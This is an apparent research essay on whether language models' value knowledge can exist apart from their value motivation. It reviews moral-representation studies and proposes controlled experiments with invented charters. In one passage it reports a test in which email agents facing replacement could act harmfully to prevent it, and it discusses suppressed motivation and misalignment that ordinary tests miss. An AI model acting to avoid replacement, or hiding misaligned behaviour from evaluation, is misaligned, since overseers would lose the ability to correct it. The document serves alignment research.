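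Even if a model lost much of its ability to report value knowledge, the rest of the model might still use that knowledge. Unfamiliar cases test this better than familiar ones, where a model can be polite out of habit without working out what anyone would mind. If a model can no longer explain why reading someone's diary is wrong but avoids comparable intrusions that its training never covered, the knowledge is probably still guiding its behavior.

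### Values that a model learns before value training

Pretrained models may already have value knowledge without value motivation, if they acquire the knowledge before anyone trains them to behave well. The evidence that they have the knowledge is fairly good. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In all seven pretrained models they tested, each direction distinguished text about its concern from text about social norms.

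Later training changed these directions but did not create them, and the changes differed between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, text about care became much easier to separate from text about social norms, while in Qwen2.5-7B all five concerns became harder to separate. In OLMo-3, the first stage of fine-tuning rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, and the later stages barely changed them.

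Moral structure also appears early. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, followed directions for six moral concerns through the pretraining of a model with about a billion weights. The average cosine between these directions rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 within 5,000 steps, then drifted down to 0.29 by step 36,000. Directions for unrelated concepts such as tense and topic had an average cosine of only 0.013 in the trained model. The component that the moral directions share may partly reflect emotion, since moral text is often emotional.

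These studies measure how a model represents moral text, which is weaker than showing that it knows what is right. A pretrained model may also have some value motivation, because it learns to continue text that is full of people acting on their values. But nobody has trained it specifically to act well, so it is the natural comparison for a model whose value motivation someone has tried to remove.

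### The knowledge-matched comparison

A model that knows human values may learn to act on them from a few examples, even if it starts with no motivation to do so. The examples only have to teach it to act on what it already knows. Quick recovery of good behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the motivation survived. The fair comparison is with a pretrained model that has the same value knowledge but no value training.

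Here are three invented results for a treated model that needs 120 examples to behave well again:

| Comparison model | Examples it needs | Savings of the treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Same knowledge, no value training | 2,000 | 94% |
| Same knowledge, no value training | 120 | 0% |
| Little knowledge, no value training | 4,000 | 97% |

In the first case, the treated model has an advantage that its knowledge can't explain, so it probably kept some of its motivation. In the second case, it has no advantage, so there is no sign that it kept any. The 97% savings in the third case could come entirely from the treated model's knowledge, because the comparison model had to learn the values as well as how to act on them.

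Real experiments suggest that the effect of knowledge can be this large. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that explain how they should behave and why, and then on examples of the behaviour. They tested the models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Compared with models that had only the examples, those that had also read the documents needed about 40 times fewer examples in one case, 60 times fewer in another and 10 times fewer in a third. Expressed as savings, these are

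$$1-\tfrac{1}{40}=97.5\%,\qquad 1-\tfrac{1}{60}=98.3\%,\qquad 1-\tfrac{1}{10}=90\%$$

None of these models had lost and regained a motivation. The documents may have supplied more than knowledge, since they describe the model's own intended character and give reasons for adopting it. They are also about a developer's specification, which only partly overlaps with human values.

Other evidence suggests such documents sometimes make little difference. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one copy of a model on about 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses a good action, and another on documents in which the AI chooses a bad one. After further training in reasoning, the two copies behaved about equally well on agentic tasks, and on average no differently from a third copy trained on neither set. The documents were mostly stories and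 reports about AI, and the experiment didn't measure how many examples a model needs to learn good behaviour. But the result is a reason to measure the effect of knowledge in each case rather than assume it is always large.

The same doubt applies to the quick re-alignment of GPT-4o with a few examples of correct health advice. A pretrained model that knows what people value might become well behaved just as quickly from the same examples. Without a comparison to such a model, the result shows only that GPT-4o had kept something useful, which could be motivation, knowledge or both.

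For a fair comparison, the pretrained model first needs training in following instructions, with examples that involve no values, because it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Baines and colleagues offer a useful pattern. They trained their control model on unrelated documents and then gave it the same later training as the other models. Researchers would also have to check that the two models' knowledge matches, because training a model to behave well can change how it represents moral concerns.

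The number of examples could also be a practical problem. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes teaching pretrained models one value at a time with 5,000 examples each. Fewer may be enough, so researchers would need to test each model repeatedly during training to see when it starts to act on the value.

### Objections to looking for hidden motivation

A suppressed motivation would show after a suitable prompt or a little retraining, and more readily than in a model that only had the knowledge. It can therefore count as a value even while the model doesn't express it. The objection that a value a model never expresses is not a value is plausible if "never" covers every possible circumstance, including unusual prompts and further training, because a motivation that made no difference in any of them would explain nothing.

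Someone could reply that the model does not hold the value while its motivation is suppressed, much as some philosophers deny that an object with a permanent internal mask has the masked disposition. On that view, the model as it stands knows human values without caring about them. But the experiment would not show that this knowledge is independent of motivation, because the model might still contain a complete basis for caring, and its knowledge might be unable to exist without one.

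A model's current disposition is enough to predict its behaviour as long as nobody changes the weights and the model meets only the kinds of input that researchers have tested. But developers often train models further, and conditional misalignment shows that ordinary tests can miss behaviour that a different kind of prompt brings out. Two models could behave equally badly today even though one has suppressed good motivation and the other has none. After training on the same 100 examples, the first might behave well and the second might not.

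The strongest objection is that selective suppression is already a dissociation, because it switches off value-driven behaviour without switching off value knowledge. This is enough to argue that knowing what is right does not guarantee acting on it, and the experiments with pressure and with the charter support that claim well. The evidence falls short only for the conclusion that either ability could exist without the other.

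### A test of independence

A convincing experiment would need values that researchers can teach in separate parts. An invented charter with arbitrary rules would work, since no model could know it from pretraining or infer one rule from another. From one pretrained model, with the same neutral training in following instructions, researchers could make three versions:

| Model | Documents that explain the rules | Examples of following them |
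|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge only | Yes | No |
| Conduct only | No | Yes |

The documents must not include demonstrations of the rules, or the knowledge-only model would learn the conduct from them. Baines and colleagues found that documents had less effect on whether models followed a rule when demonstrations of that rule were removed. Experimenters would also need to question the conduct-only model about the rules. If it had worked them out from the examples, there would be no model with the conduct alone.

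Researchers would then try to remove the behavior from one copy of the full model and the knowledge from another. The two treatments should do similar amounts of general damage. Researchers would then test each copy for recovery.

To test conduct, researchers would train the treated copy and the knowledge-only model on the same examples of following some rules, then test both on the other rules. If the motivation was gone, the treated copy should learn no faster and no more broadly than the knowledge-only model. Researchers would also retrain an untreated copy of the full model in the same way, to show how much recovery the test could detect. This comparison matters because models that learn to follow some rules may not readily follow others. Even without any attempt at removal, charter documents and examples for five rules led models to follow two further rules only 53% of the time in one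 case and 37% in another.

To test for knowledge, researchers would have the treated copy and the conduct-only model read statements of some rules and answer questions about the rest. They should also test both on cases that the explanations settle but the original examples did not cover. If the treated copy can't state the rules but handles these cases better than the conduct-only model, its knowledge still guides its conduct.

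Tests of all the models should also include prompts that resemble the original documents or examples, role-play, other languages and long tasks, since a block may hold in one setting and not in another. They should use several kinds of recovery method, because fine-tuning on related examples, fine-tuning on unrelated text, rounding the weights and reversing changes in the activations each undo different sorts of block, and a treatment designed to resist one may fail against another. The case for independence would be strong if the copy without the conduct matched the knowledge-only model on every test, and the copy without the knowledge matched the conduct-only model and still followed the rules.

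Only part of this experiment can be run with human values. Pretrained models can roughly stand in for the knowledge-only model. A conduct-only model would have to understand people well enough to treat them decently without knowing what they value, and almost all writing about people reveals some of what they value. Filtering that information out of the pretraining data would probably leave too little to learn from, so a full test of whether a model can act on values it does not know may be possible only with invented values.
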